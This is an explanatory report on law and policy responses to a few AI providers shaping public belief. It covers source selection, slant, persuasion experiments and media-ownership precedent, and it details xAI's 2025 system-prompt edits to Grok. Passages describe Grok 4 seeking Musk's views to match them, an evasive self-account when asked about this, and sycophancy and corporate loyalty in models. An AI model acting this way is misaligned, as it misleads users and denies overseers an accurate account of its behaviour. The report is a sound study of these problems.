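# Legal and institutional responses to concentrated influence over belief from AI systems

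## What it means for a few AI companies to influence what people believe

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them about elections, symptoms, tenancy law and the day's news, and a few companies run the ones that most people use. These companies are providers, meaning that they offer an AI system to the public and can change how it behaves. Providers therefore have what philosophers call epistemic influence, the ability to affect what people believe, which sources they see and how sure they are, whether or not anyone intends it. Scholars and regulators disagree about how far existing law covers this influence when few companies hold it, and about whether government attempts to correct it would do more damage than the companies do.

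When someone asks ChatGPT what the government plans to do about disability benefits, decisions by AI companies and publishers determine which news outlets the answer draws on. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. According to IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026), ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58 per cent of its answers, the Telegraph in 4 per cent and the BBC in none. The Guardian had signed a licensing deal. The BBC had tried to stop AI companies from using its content, and OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, appears to have respected that.

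The BBC's refusal had different results across AI tools. Perplexity drew on the BBC for 36 per cent of queries, although, as Tobitt (2026) points out in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, the BBC blocks its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages). Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, used the BBC for 52.5 per cent of queries, while Google's Gemini never did. The answer in Leeds therefore depends on a broadcaster's policy, a newspaper's contract and how each provider responded to both. Training, hidden instructions and search results also shape the wording.

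This was a small test at one moment, and it counted links without measuring whether anyone's beliefs changed. A deal with OpenAI also cannot explain why the Guardian came top on Gemini, at 53 per cent. But the test illustrates how many parties influence a single answer.

### Persuasion, slant and selection

Epistemic influence comes in at least three forms, and a legal rule that catches one can easily miss the others.

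The most familiar form of influence is deliberate persuasion, where someone uses an AI system to change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI beat skilled human persuaders and that a much smaller effect was still detectable five to ten months later. The paper also argues that the company that supplies an AI persuader can gain power even when all its customers have equal access. If two campaigns both hire the best one available, neither gains on the other, but both now depend on the supplier.

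A slant is a consistent tilt of answers towards one side of a disputed question, measured against a stated baseline, and training can produce one without anyone having chosen it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. A user reading the answers could not tell whether anyone intended this. Flattery is a related case. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) traces chatbots' habit of agreeing with their users partly to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's tone and refusals. A flattering assistant can leave each person surer of what they already thought without pushing a whole population left or right, so the definition of epistemic influence has to include confidence as well as belief.

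Another form of influence is selecting what people see at all, as happened in Leeds. A search engine returns a ranked list, and someone scanning it can notice that two newspapers disagree. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes the move from that list to a single fluent synthesis as a transfer of epistemic agency, in which the user still feels they understand but can no longer check. Selection is hard to separate from slant, since an answer can also tilt judgement through evaluative framing or emphasis. *Polistemics* (2026) treats that route separately from whether the answer represents its evidence accurately.

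The form of influence matters legally because the forms differ in intent. A ban on manipulation can cover deliberate persuasion if someone can prove the intent. The ban will be hard to apply to a slant that nobody chose, and in the case of an omission there may be no false or manipulative sentence to cite.

### Power to and power over

AI assistants also make people more capable, and lawmakers who ignore this will write bad laws. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes assistants as intermediaries that help people understand official texts, draft what they want to say and deal with institutions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) predicts that well-grounded systems will flag bad arguments in public debate and help people when the other side knows far more than they do.

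Political philosophers call this kind of gain "power to", meaning the ability to get things done, while "power over" is a relation between two parties. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) says that Alice has power over Bob when she can get him to do things he otherwise wouldn't, whether by affecting how his life goes, changing his options, or changing his beliefs and desires. A single answer may make the woman in Leeds better able to contest a benefits decision and also give OpenAI some power over what she thinks the decision is about. The two kinds of power tend to grow together, because people rely more on an assistant that helps them. "Users like it" is therefore a poor reply to a complaint about power, even though it is a good reply to one about quality.

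Lazar measures A's power over B along three dimensions: its degree (how strongly A can affect B), its scope (how much of B's life it covers) and its concentration (how many people A can affect). Even a tiny degree of power can matter. If ten million voters are split evenly and an assistant moves one voter in 200 from one side to the other, those 50,000 switches produce a majority of 100,000, though no single voter has much to complain about. This assumes that the pushes all go the same way. Twenty assistants with unrelated slants would partly cancel each other out, while a single dominant assistant would have no others to offset its slant, so the argument depends heavily on concentration.

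Making every answer accurate would help a great deal, but it would not fully solve the problem. The Blog of the APA's *On Epistemic Domination* (2025) gives the example of someone who can keep you from learning their dog's name without lying, by withholding the evidence and discouraging others from supplying it. An assistant with room for only five facts out of five hundred always leaves something out, and Lazar thinks there is no neutral way to choose, because people disagree deeply about which information matters.

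Lazar argues that power should be judged on three things: whether its results are good, how the holder uses it (consistently, with reasons, open to challenge), and who holds it. In his example, Covid contact tracing, Google and Apple decided how phones would weigh privacy against public health, and they chose a design that could not feed into manual tracing by health authorities. Lazar objects that this decision wasn't theirs to make, even if they weighed the two correctly.

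### Four conditions for private governance

Editors, teachers and librarians also select what people see, and nobody proposes tribunals to oversee them. Lazar himself says that power is everywhere and not necessarily bad. The case for a legal response therefore needs a criterion for distinguishing the influence that calls for one from ordinary influence.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, offers a filter. A company's terms of service can settle what research people may do, what content is acceptable and when an account gets suspended. Such terms remain private in legal form, but they can work like rules for a public space. Marciniak thinks the risk to rights is greatest when four conditions coincide:

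- the service is important to taking part in economic or social life;
- the provider is hard to replace;
- its decisions are opaque;
- no effective review is available.

The four conditions include neither size alone nor inaccuracy. Marciniak says that concentration can affect rights even when a particular output is technically correct. The conditions are an analytical framework, not a legal test.

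AI assistants are somewhat important as a source of news. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) found that 21 per cent of UK adults had used an AI tool for news in the past month and 13 per cent had used ChatGPT, while the BBC reached 80 per cent. The case for assistants' importance is stronger when health, law and dealings with the state are also counted.

A provider's lawyers would focus on arguing that users can easily replace it. For casual users they have a decent case, since opening a rival assistant takes a minute. But in IPPR's test, a reader who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini would still not have found the BBC, and Marciniak notes that models which look separate may depend on the same cloud company, chip supplier or distribution platform. Switching is also much harder for an organisation that has built its files, security and staff habits around one provider.

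These systems seem opaque almost by design. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (Riva, 2025) compares them to other infrastructure, which people notice only when it breaks, and nothing breaks when a newspaper is missing. This also affects review, because even if somebody would hear the woman in Leeds, she has no reason to think there is anything to appeal against.

### What property, contract and market-access law are for

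Three bodies of law already govern the dealings behind her answer, and each protects something definite.

Property law protects an owner's control over a thing, including intangible things such as the copyright in an article. It applies when someone takes, copies or uses the thing without permission. The BBC made this kind of complaint in 2025 when, as IPPR reports, it threatened Perplexity with legal action for using its content.

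Contract law protects promises that people have exchanged. When a promise is broken, as a rule only the parties can bring a claim. The Guardian's licence and the terms of service that a ChatGPT user accepts are both contracts.

Market-access law decides who may enter a market and on what terms. Its older part, competition law, protects rivalry between firms, and authorities act when rivals collude, when a dominant firm abuses its position or when a merger would reduce competition. Its newer part imposes duties before any harm occurs. *Between the cracks* (Seipp, Helberger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the EU's Digital Markets Act places such duties on "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach users. A British publishers' body made a market-access argument when, in response to IPPR's findings, it asked the competition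 authority to stop Google from using its dominance to make publishers supply its chatbots for free.

The natural claimant under property, contract or competition law is never the person whose beliefs are at stake, such as the woman in Leeds. Nobody took her property, and nobody broke a promise to her unless the terms guaranteed a range of sources, which would be surprising. A competition case might eventually help her, but it would depend on what happened to rivals or publishers. Rights-based rules for online platforms do put the individual first, but Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that such rules struggle with aggregate effects on public knowledge because they treat violations of each person's rights separately.

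### Why democracies separate power over opinion from economic power

Newspapers and broadcasting raised the same difficulty long before AI did, and many democracies responded with ownership rules. *Media Concentration*, an article by the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker (2002), recounts the American history. In 1938 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, refused a radio licence to an applicant that already controlled another station in the area. In the 1940s it capped national ownership at six FM radio and three television stations, and in 1953 it raised the cap to seven of each. In 1975 it barred common ownership of a newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community. France went further in 1944 by limiting each owner to one daily newspaper, though it never enforced the rule effectively.

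Baker concludes that the FCC wanted these rules to increase the number of people who independently decide what to publish. Concern about prices cannot explain the rules, because seven stations in seven different cities do not compete with one another, and owning them all gives nobody the power to charge more. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas* describes a division of labour still in place in the 1990s, in which competition law dealt with price, output and consumer welfare, and the FCC dealt with worries about media power.

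Baker argues for dispersed media ownership first on democratic grounds. He says power over public opinion should be widely spread for the same reason that votes are, and he points to Silvio Berlusconi, who bought Italy's three main private television networks and used them to get himself elected prime minister twice. His second argument is that dispersed ownership is safer, because many watchdogs are harder to buy or frighten than a few. He also expects it to bring in more owners who care about good journalism and less about maximizing profit. These became the three main arguments of his later book, *Media Concentration and Democracy*. One reviewer of the book judged that Baker had defended them inadequately, in theory and on the evidence.

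Baker himself reports an economic objection to dispersing ownership, which is that it can reduce variety. A company that owns five channels has little reason to compete against itself, so it may serve five different tastes, while five separate owners all pursue the same majority. Baker answers that variety is not the only goal, because dispersed power is part of what makes a system democratic. Whether one accepts this answer matters for AI. Ten independent assistants would satisfy an ownership rule even if they all relied on the same newspaper, which would do little for readers. If one dominant assistant drew on forty newsrooms instead, readers would benefit, but the concentration of power that Baker objects to would remain.

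American law has mostly moved away from Baker's view. Congress lifted the national limit on radio ownership in 1996, when the largest group had fewer than 40 stations. By September 2000, one owner had more than 1,000. Europe has kept the older idea under the name "opinion power", the power to influence how individuals and the public form their views. According to Seipp and colleagues, Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act requires member states to assess how media mergers would affect pluralism and editorial independence as well as competition.

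*Dealing with Opinion Power in the Platform World* finds that media concentration law in its current form does not apply to platforms. According to the UK Parliament's *The future of news*, British ministers can ask for a public interest test on media mergers, but when the government consulted on extending the regime to online news, it said it intended to exclude aggregators and online intermediaries.

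### What a good response has to answer

Anyone designing a remedy first has to establish whose choice shaped the AI system's answer and whether an outsider could prove it. In the Leeds case, the candidates include OpenAI, a broadcaster and a newspaper, and an order addressed to the wrong one will do nothing. They also have to establish whether the choice changed what people believe, by how much, and compared with what. A skewed set of links is a reason to look for an effect on belief, but it doesn't show that there was one.

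The next questions are about law. Does an existing rule already give someone a claim, and is the claimant the person affected? If a new tool is necessary, what can it detect, change and prevent? A tool can easily do one of these without the others. IPPR proposes "nutrition labels" that would show where AI answers come from, and such a label might well reveal that the BBC is missing from the sources without getting it included.

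The last question is who would hold the new regulatory power, and what would stop them from using it to tilt AI systems' answers. Baker, who wanted more structural regulation of the media, warned of this kind of abuse. When the Washington Post broke the Watergate story, President Nixon planned to retaliate by making trouble over the renewal of the company's broadcast licences.

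## Finding out who controls an AI system's answers

A complaint about an AI answer needs to be directed at someone who could have changed that answer. For an assistant such as ChatGPT, this could be whoever controls any of at least eight things: the chips, the cloud, the training data, post-training, the system prompt, grounding, the assistant's memory of the user, and the default settings on phones and browsers. Some of these take years to change and others take minutes, and outsiders can inspect only a few of them.

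Dragomir (2026), in *Who Owns the Answer*, sorts the points of control over an AI system's answers by how much outsiders can see. Regulators can already observe which sources an answer cites, which publishers have licensing deals and which block crawlers. They can partly observe who depends on whose models and data centres. They mostly cannot see full training datasets, a company's internal work on its model's behaviour or confidential contracts. Dragomir wants regulators to act on what they can see now and to build disclosure duties for the rest over time. But providers can make some of their quickest and cheapest changes where outsiders see only what the provider chooses to show.

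### Chips and cloud

AI companies buy most of their chips from one designer, Nvidia. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics processors at 80 to 95 per cent. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, manufactures Nvidia's chips with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells, for up to $200 million each. Those figures are a few years old, and Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) points out that Google now makes its own AI chips.

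Even so, a handful of firms and the governments that regulate them decide who gets chips. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, writes that states keep formidable power over such strategic inputs. Control over chips determines who can run an assistant at all, but nobody can use it to tilt a single answer about disability benefits. The rest of the industry would also quickly notice a cut in supply.

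The cloud, meaning the rented data centres where most models run, works in a similar way. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate it, and any of them can raise the price of a service, delay it or refuse to host it. Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is unusually well documented, and it changed twice in six months. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, any API product that OpenAI developed with another company had to run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. (An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.) On 27 April 2026 the two companies amended the agreement. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the same list of terms:

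- Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner, and OpenAI's products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.
- OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft stops paying a share in return.
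- Microsoft remains a major shareholder.

OpenAI's former exclusivity with Microsoft affected who could buy its models. Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious* quotes a leaked memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote that the partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". OpenAI has been able to work with other companies since April, but it still has large financial ties to Microsoft. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27 per cent and OpenAI's commitment to buy Azure services at $250 billion. According to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026), Microsoft earned $10 billion from its OpenAI agreements in a single quarter, nearly 11 per cent of its revenue.

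Dragomir interprets these arrangements as a form of dependency that ordinary media-ownership data would miss. The licence probably affects the content of answers more than the hosting does, because it lets Microsoft build products on OpenAI's models for years and write the instructions those models are given. A regulator who found a slant in one of those products would first have to work out which of the two companies had introduced it.

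### Training data and post-training

A provider decides what to train its model on, but publishers limit its choices by selling licences or refusing access. In December 2023 OpenAI announced a partnership with Axel Springer, which publishes Politico and the German tabloid BILD. Dragomir reports that large publishers have signed such deals while most local, indigenous and non-English journalism is not covered by them, and that the terms are confidential. Critics also argue that training builds majority ways of knowing into a model.

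Changing a model's answers through its training data is slow and expensive because the provider has to train the model again. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. Outsiders rarely learn what data a model was trained on unless its owner announces it. In June 2025 Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, asked users of his social network X for things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", so that xAI could train its chatbot Grok on them. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that second-hand smoke isn't real, but only xAI knows whether it trained Grok on any of them.

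Post-training costs less because it starts from an existing model. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the provider adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. The provider picks these people and writes their guidelines, but it doesn't always get the result it wanted. In 2025, OpenAI found that a version of GPT-4o had started flattering users, which Goldstein and Salib take as a sign that too much training on users' preferences makes a model worse.

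Some providers state publicly how they want their models to answer. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, a Fox News article, reports that OpenAI cited its Model Spec, a public document which says that ChatGPT should "assume an objective point of view". OpenAI added that fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses in its own tests showed political bias. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". Such statements are useful evidence of intent, but outsiders have to test for themselves whether the models behave as advertised.

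Auditors also have to test a model while it is still available. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used the same conversations about abortion to compare Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested that July. Grok 4.3 took positions more readily, and the positions had changed. The study concludes that nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended this or whether it followed from other training decisions. Nobody can rerun the comparison either, since xAI no longer offers Grok 3. An auditor who scored refusals as neutral and looked only at the average would have missed the change.

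### The system prompt

Before a user's question reaches a language model, the provider's software adds a block of standing instructions, called the system prompt, to the start of the question. The model then generates its answer as a continuation of the combined text. An employee can change the system prompt by editing its text, without altering the model, and the new version applies to every conversation that begins afterwards. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such a system responds.

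Users normally don't see a chatbot's system prompt. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a May 2025 story in The Verge, found that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies it checked that had published theirs. Anthropic has continued to publish its prompts, and *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) cites the one for Claude Opus 5. People have had to trick other companies' chatbots, such as Microsoft's Bing, into repeating their instructions. Even when a company publishes a prompt, users have to trust that it is the version the company runs.

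### Grounding, memory and defaults

When an assistant grounds an answer, its software turns the question into one or more searches, fetches the results and gives the model extracts from them along with the question. The model then writes its answer from that material. The provider decides which search index to use (the stored and ranked copy of the web that a search engine consults) and how many results to pass on. Whoever runs the index decides the ranking. Publishers decide whether to let crawlers access their sites, as the BBC's case showed. Some of these choices are software settings that a provider can change in a day, while others depend on contracts.

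Grounding leaves better evidence than anything else on the list because answers often include links, which allowed IPPR to count sources. Ordinary users rarely open these links. A Pew Research Center study, which Dragomir cites, tracked 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in 2025 and found that those who saw an AI summary clicked a link inside it in 1 per cent of visits.

One provider's output can also become another provider's source. xAI's model writes an online encyclopedia called Grokipedia, which launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. By March 2026 AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026), so people who have never used an xAI product may be reading answers based on it. The study compares how Wikipedia and Grokipedia report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion ban. Wikipedia's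 sentence is neutral in tone, while Grokipedia's begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text put the probability that the writer supports conservatives close to zero for Wikipedia's sentence and close to one for Grokipedia's. Since about April 2026 xAI has not reviewed the edits that users suggest, so readers who object to the wording have little chance of changing it.

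Memory, like grounding, affects answers by adding text to the model's input. The assistant's software stores facts about the user and includes some of them with the next question. The provider decides what to store and when to use it, and can change this as easily as it can change a prompt. Memory is harder for outsiders to examine than grounding, because a researcher who opens a fresh account has no history for the software to use. Two users could ask the same question and get answers with different slants without ever knowing it.

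The maker of a phone, browser or operating system decides which assistant opens by default when someone presses a button, often under a contract like those at issue in the American search case against Google. Anyone can see which assistant is the default, but the contract's price and conditions are usually secret. A company with a popular app can install its own assistant without negotiating such a contract, as Musk did on X, where users summon Grok by tagging it in a post.

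An AI product's brand may not identify the model that writes its answers. In October 2026, Musk announced that an xAI product would use a model from Anthropic, one of xAI's main rivals (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). A person who complained to xAI about one of the product's answers might be complaining about Anthropic's post-training.

### How xAI changed Grok's answers in 2025

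In February 2025, some users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and had it display its reasoning. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had pushed the change without approval, that Musk had no part in it, and that xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025).

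In mid-May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and taxes. On 15 May, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review. By xAI's account, people inside the company had altered Grok's political answers without permission twice in three months. Users noticed both changes before xAI announced them.

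xAI authorised the changes to Grok that summer. In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had added instructions that Grok should "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the non-profit CivAI, explained that a company can change an AI system's behaviour quickly in this way without a full update.

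On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline and removed the instructions it held responsible. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI's apology blamed the system prompt and said the underlying model was not at fault. On 11 July xAI added new instructions warning Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

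The New York Times then measured the effect of these edits. Through the API, it asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives some of the results. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say "without neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Asked how many genders there are, it answered "potentially infinite" under the 8 July prompt and two under the 11 July prompt.

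The updates moved Grok's answers both left and right. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as finding that by 11 July the updates had pushed answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy. On about a third of the questions, mostly about social issues such as abortion, the answers "had moved to the left". heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* adds that the first update after the Hitler posts shifted the answers significantly leftwards, until xAI reversed it days later. Musk presumably wanted neither leftward shift. A system prompt takes little effort to change and can have a large effect, but the people who write one can't be sure what that effect will be, so a regulator can't infer their intentions from the direction the answers moved.

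The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This comparison is the best evidence in the affair. The two products probably use the same underlying model. If so, most of the slant comes from the prompt, and much less from the training data and post-training. xAI was also selling businesses a more neutral product than it gave the public on X.

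Outsiders were unusually lucky in this case. The Times needed the old prompts to rebuild the old behaviour, and until its second scandal, in May, xAI had not promised to publish them. Musk also tends to announce his plans. When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation", Musk said he would "fix that by morning". According to WBUR (2025), the answer then changed to "low fertility rates". A provider that kept its prompts private and whose owner stayed off social media could have made the same changes with no public record.

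Published prompts do not reveal everything that shapes a system's answers. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Within days, users found that when they asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it first searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that nothing in the prompt told it to do this. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, got a similar result when it asked about the New York mayoral election, although most of its questions produced no such search.

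xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that the model had no opinion of its own but knew that xAI had made it, and so looked for the company's or Musk's views in order to match them. On 15 July xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis". It also said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. So the habit apparently came from training, grounding supplied Musk's posts, and xAI used the prompt to suppress the result. Someone who read only the published prompt would have found nothing wrong. People noticed because Grok displayed its searches as it worked. When AFP asked the chatbot itself whether it had instructions to consult Musk's opinions, it denied this, which was accurate as far as the prompt went and no help in explaining the behaviour.

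### Is AI a natural monopoly?

One provider's slant matters less if people have many others to turn to, so it matters how many providers the market can sustain. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. For two firms that split the total quantity Q into Q₁ and Q₂, this means C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production.

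The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman argue that AI has the features of a natural monopoly. Training a model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost falls as a company gains users. Narechania has also argued that a popular system collects more data from its users, which improves it and attracts more users. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that concentration could give a few companies outsized influence over the information ecosystem. They want early regulation because delay gives those companies time to entrench themselves economically and politically.

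Goldstein and Salib reply that the costs of entry are small beside the market. They suggest that training a leading model costs about $1 billion and answering its users' questions perhaps $5 billion, against more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. These figures partly support the other side, because a single firm would still be cheaper. If the running cost per question is the same for everyone, one firm could serve those users for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model would spend $7 billion between them. But an extra $1 billion won't keep a serious rival out of a $13 billion market, which matters more to anyone worried about having only one assistant to choose from.

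Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that companies can follow close behind the leaders cheaply. The cost of training a model of given ability halves about every eight months, so a model that cost $100 million would cost $12.5 million to match two years later. The Chinese company DeepSeek beat this trend in late 2024, when it reported training a model better than GPT-4 for just over $5 million. Critics said that this figure left out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published figure leaves out research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method. A large gain in ability also takes a vast increase in computing power, so a company that accepts being slightly behind saves most of the money. Goldstein and Salib put the lag at about six months.

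They also think the argument about user data is out of date. Companies now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the correct ones. For this, a company needs a good supply of problems and practice environments, which its engineers build, and user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant".

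Even if they are wrong and AI companies do gain market power, Goldstein and Salib would do "nothing, at least for now". They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to push them but still keep enough profit to reward them. On this view, four firms at the frontier with cheap imitators close behind may be nearly ideal, and a regulator who set prices or standards would slow innovation.

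### What cheap models leave untouched

Events so far support Goldstein and Salib's view of the models themselves. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were still only some months behind the frontier. In November Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was running an open-weight model from the Qwen family on his laptop. Microsoft has also entered the market. According to HotHardware, Microsoft unveiled seven in-house models in 2026, including a reasoning model it trained without help from OpenAI's models.

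Open weights also take some control away from the developer. Whoever runs the model writes the system prompt, chooses the sources it draws on for answers, and can redo the post-training. A public broadcaster or a university could do this with a modest budget, though it would still inherit the developer's choice of training data.

Downloading a model doesn't give anyone a search index or a place on a phone's home screen. Goldstein and Salib deliberately exclude chips, cloud computing, phones and the effects of owning several layers at once from their analysis, and they don't discuss defaults or search. Narechania and Sitaraman had already argued that open models don't change the concentration in chips and cloud computing, and that dominant platforms have previously used open systems to entrench themselves.

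Cheap models might strengthen the companies that control distribution. When several models are almost equally good, a company that already has the users can switch between suppliers. The xAI product that uses Anthropic's model fits this pattern, since xAI keeps the users and presumably writes the instructions. The point about user data is similarly incomplete. Even if an assistant's memory does nothing to improve the next model, a person who has spent two years telling the assistant about her health and family has a reason to stay with it.

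Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year at profit margins of about 1 per cent and are still "immensely powerful", despite having no monopoly power. They don't claim that competition would make such companies harmless. They favour more public governance of what AI companies decide, and object mainly to using antimonopoly law to achieve it. Their position is compatible with Baker's concern about who decides what the public hears, which never depended on anyone's ability to raise prices. Their case for leaving the market alone is fairly strong for models, but they say little about defaults or grounding.

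### Measuring concentration layer by layer

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage market share and add up the results. A market with a single firm scores 100² = 10,000, and one with many tiny firms scores close to zero.

Suppose four assistants each have a quarter of the users. Their concentration score, the sum of their squared percentage shares, is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If all four ground their answers on the same search index, one firm has the whole market at the index layer, where the score is 10,000. If open-weight models then let six more companies in, and ten assistants share the users equally while relying on that same index, the score among assistants falls to 10 × 10² = 1,000 but the index score stays at 10,000. A regulator who looked only at assistants would report a great improvement,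 although every grounded answer would still depend on one company's ranking. If instead two of the original four shared an index and the other two each had their own, the index layer would score 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750.

A high score shows that many answers depend on one company, but the regulator still has to ask how much that company can influence them. Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the AI chip market, which gives a score of at least 6,400, yet it has no practical way to slant an answer about benefits. Assistants that share a search index can still give different answers. In IPPR's test, AI Overviews and Gemini treated the BBC very differently, even though Google runs both. The index score also covers only the answers that use search. If the four assistants in the example searched the web for two questions in every five, the index company's ranking would not affect the answers to the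 other three.

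## Measuring whether control over answers changes beliefs

A company can control an answer without changing what anyone thinks, because readers may ignore, disbelieve or forget it. Anyone who wants to regulate providers for their influence therefore needs evidence of how answers affect people's beliefs, as well as of what the answers say. Researchers who told models to persuade people have measured large effects. Others have found slants and errors in what everyday assistants tell users, but have rarely measured those users' beliefs. Public arguments about AI and democracy often wrongly apply the effect sizes from the persuasion experiments to everyone who uses an assistant.

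### What models can do when told to persuade

The two best-known experiments appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in Britain rated how far they agreed with statements about political issues before and after talking with a model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a fixed position using one of eight strategies, picked at random. They then compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. According to *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025), nearly 77,000 British voters took part, and the conversations covered more than 700 topics.

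A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.94 percentage points further than a written message from the same model, a 41 per cent larger effect. This implies that the conversation shifted views by about 10 points and the message by about 7. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

The Nature study dealt with candidates in real elections. According to *Voters can be rapidly swayed by AI chatbots* (2025), it included more than 2,300 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles for their countries' 2025 elections. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. On a 100-point scale, the chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely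 Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on both studies, said that about one in 25 American participants and one in 10 Canadian and Polish participants changed how they said they would vote. A third of the effect remained in the United States after a month. Rand added that saying how one will vote is different from voting.

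Chatbots barred from using facts were much less persuasive. Most of the factual claims were accurate, though chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones. Rand pointed out that accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In August 2025, some participants watched a short video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, while others had a text conversation with a chatbot that argued for the same policy. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and an advertisement's was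 5.9, but the researchers had to estimate the second figure from an earlier survey because a technical fault had blanked out the advertisement.

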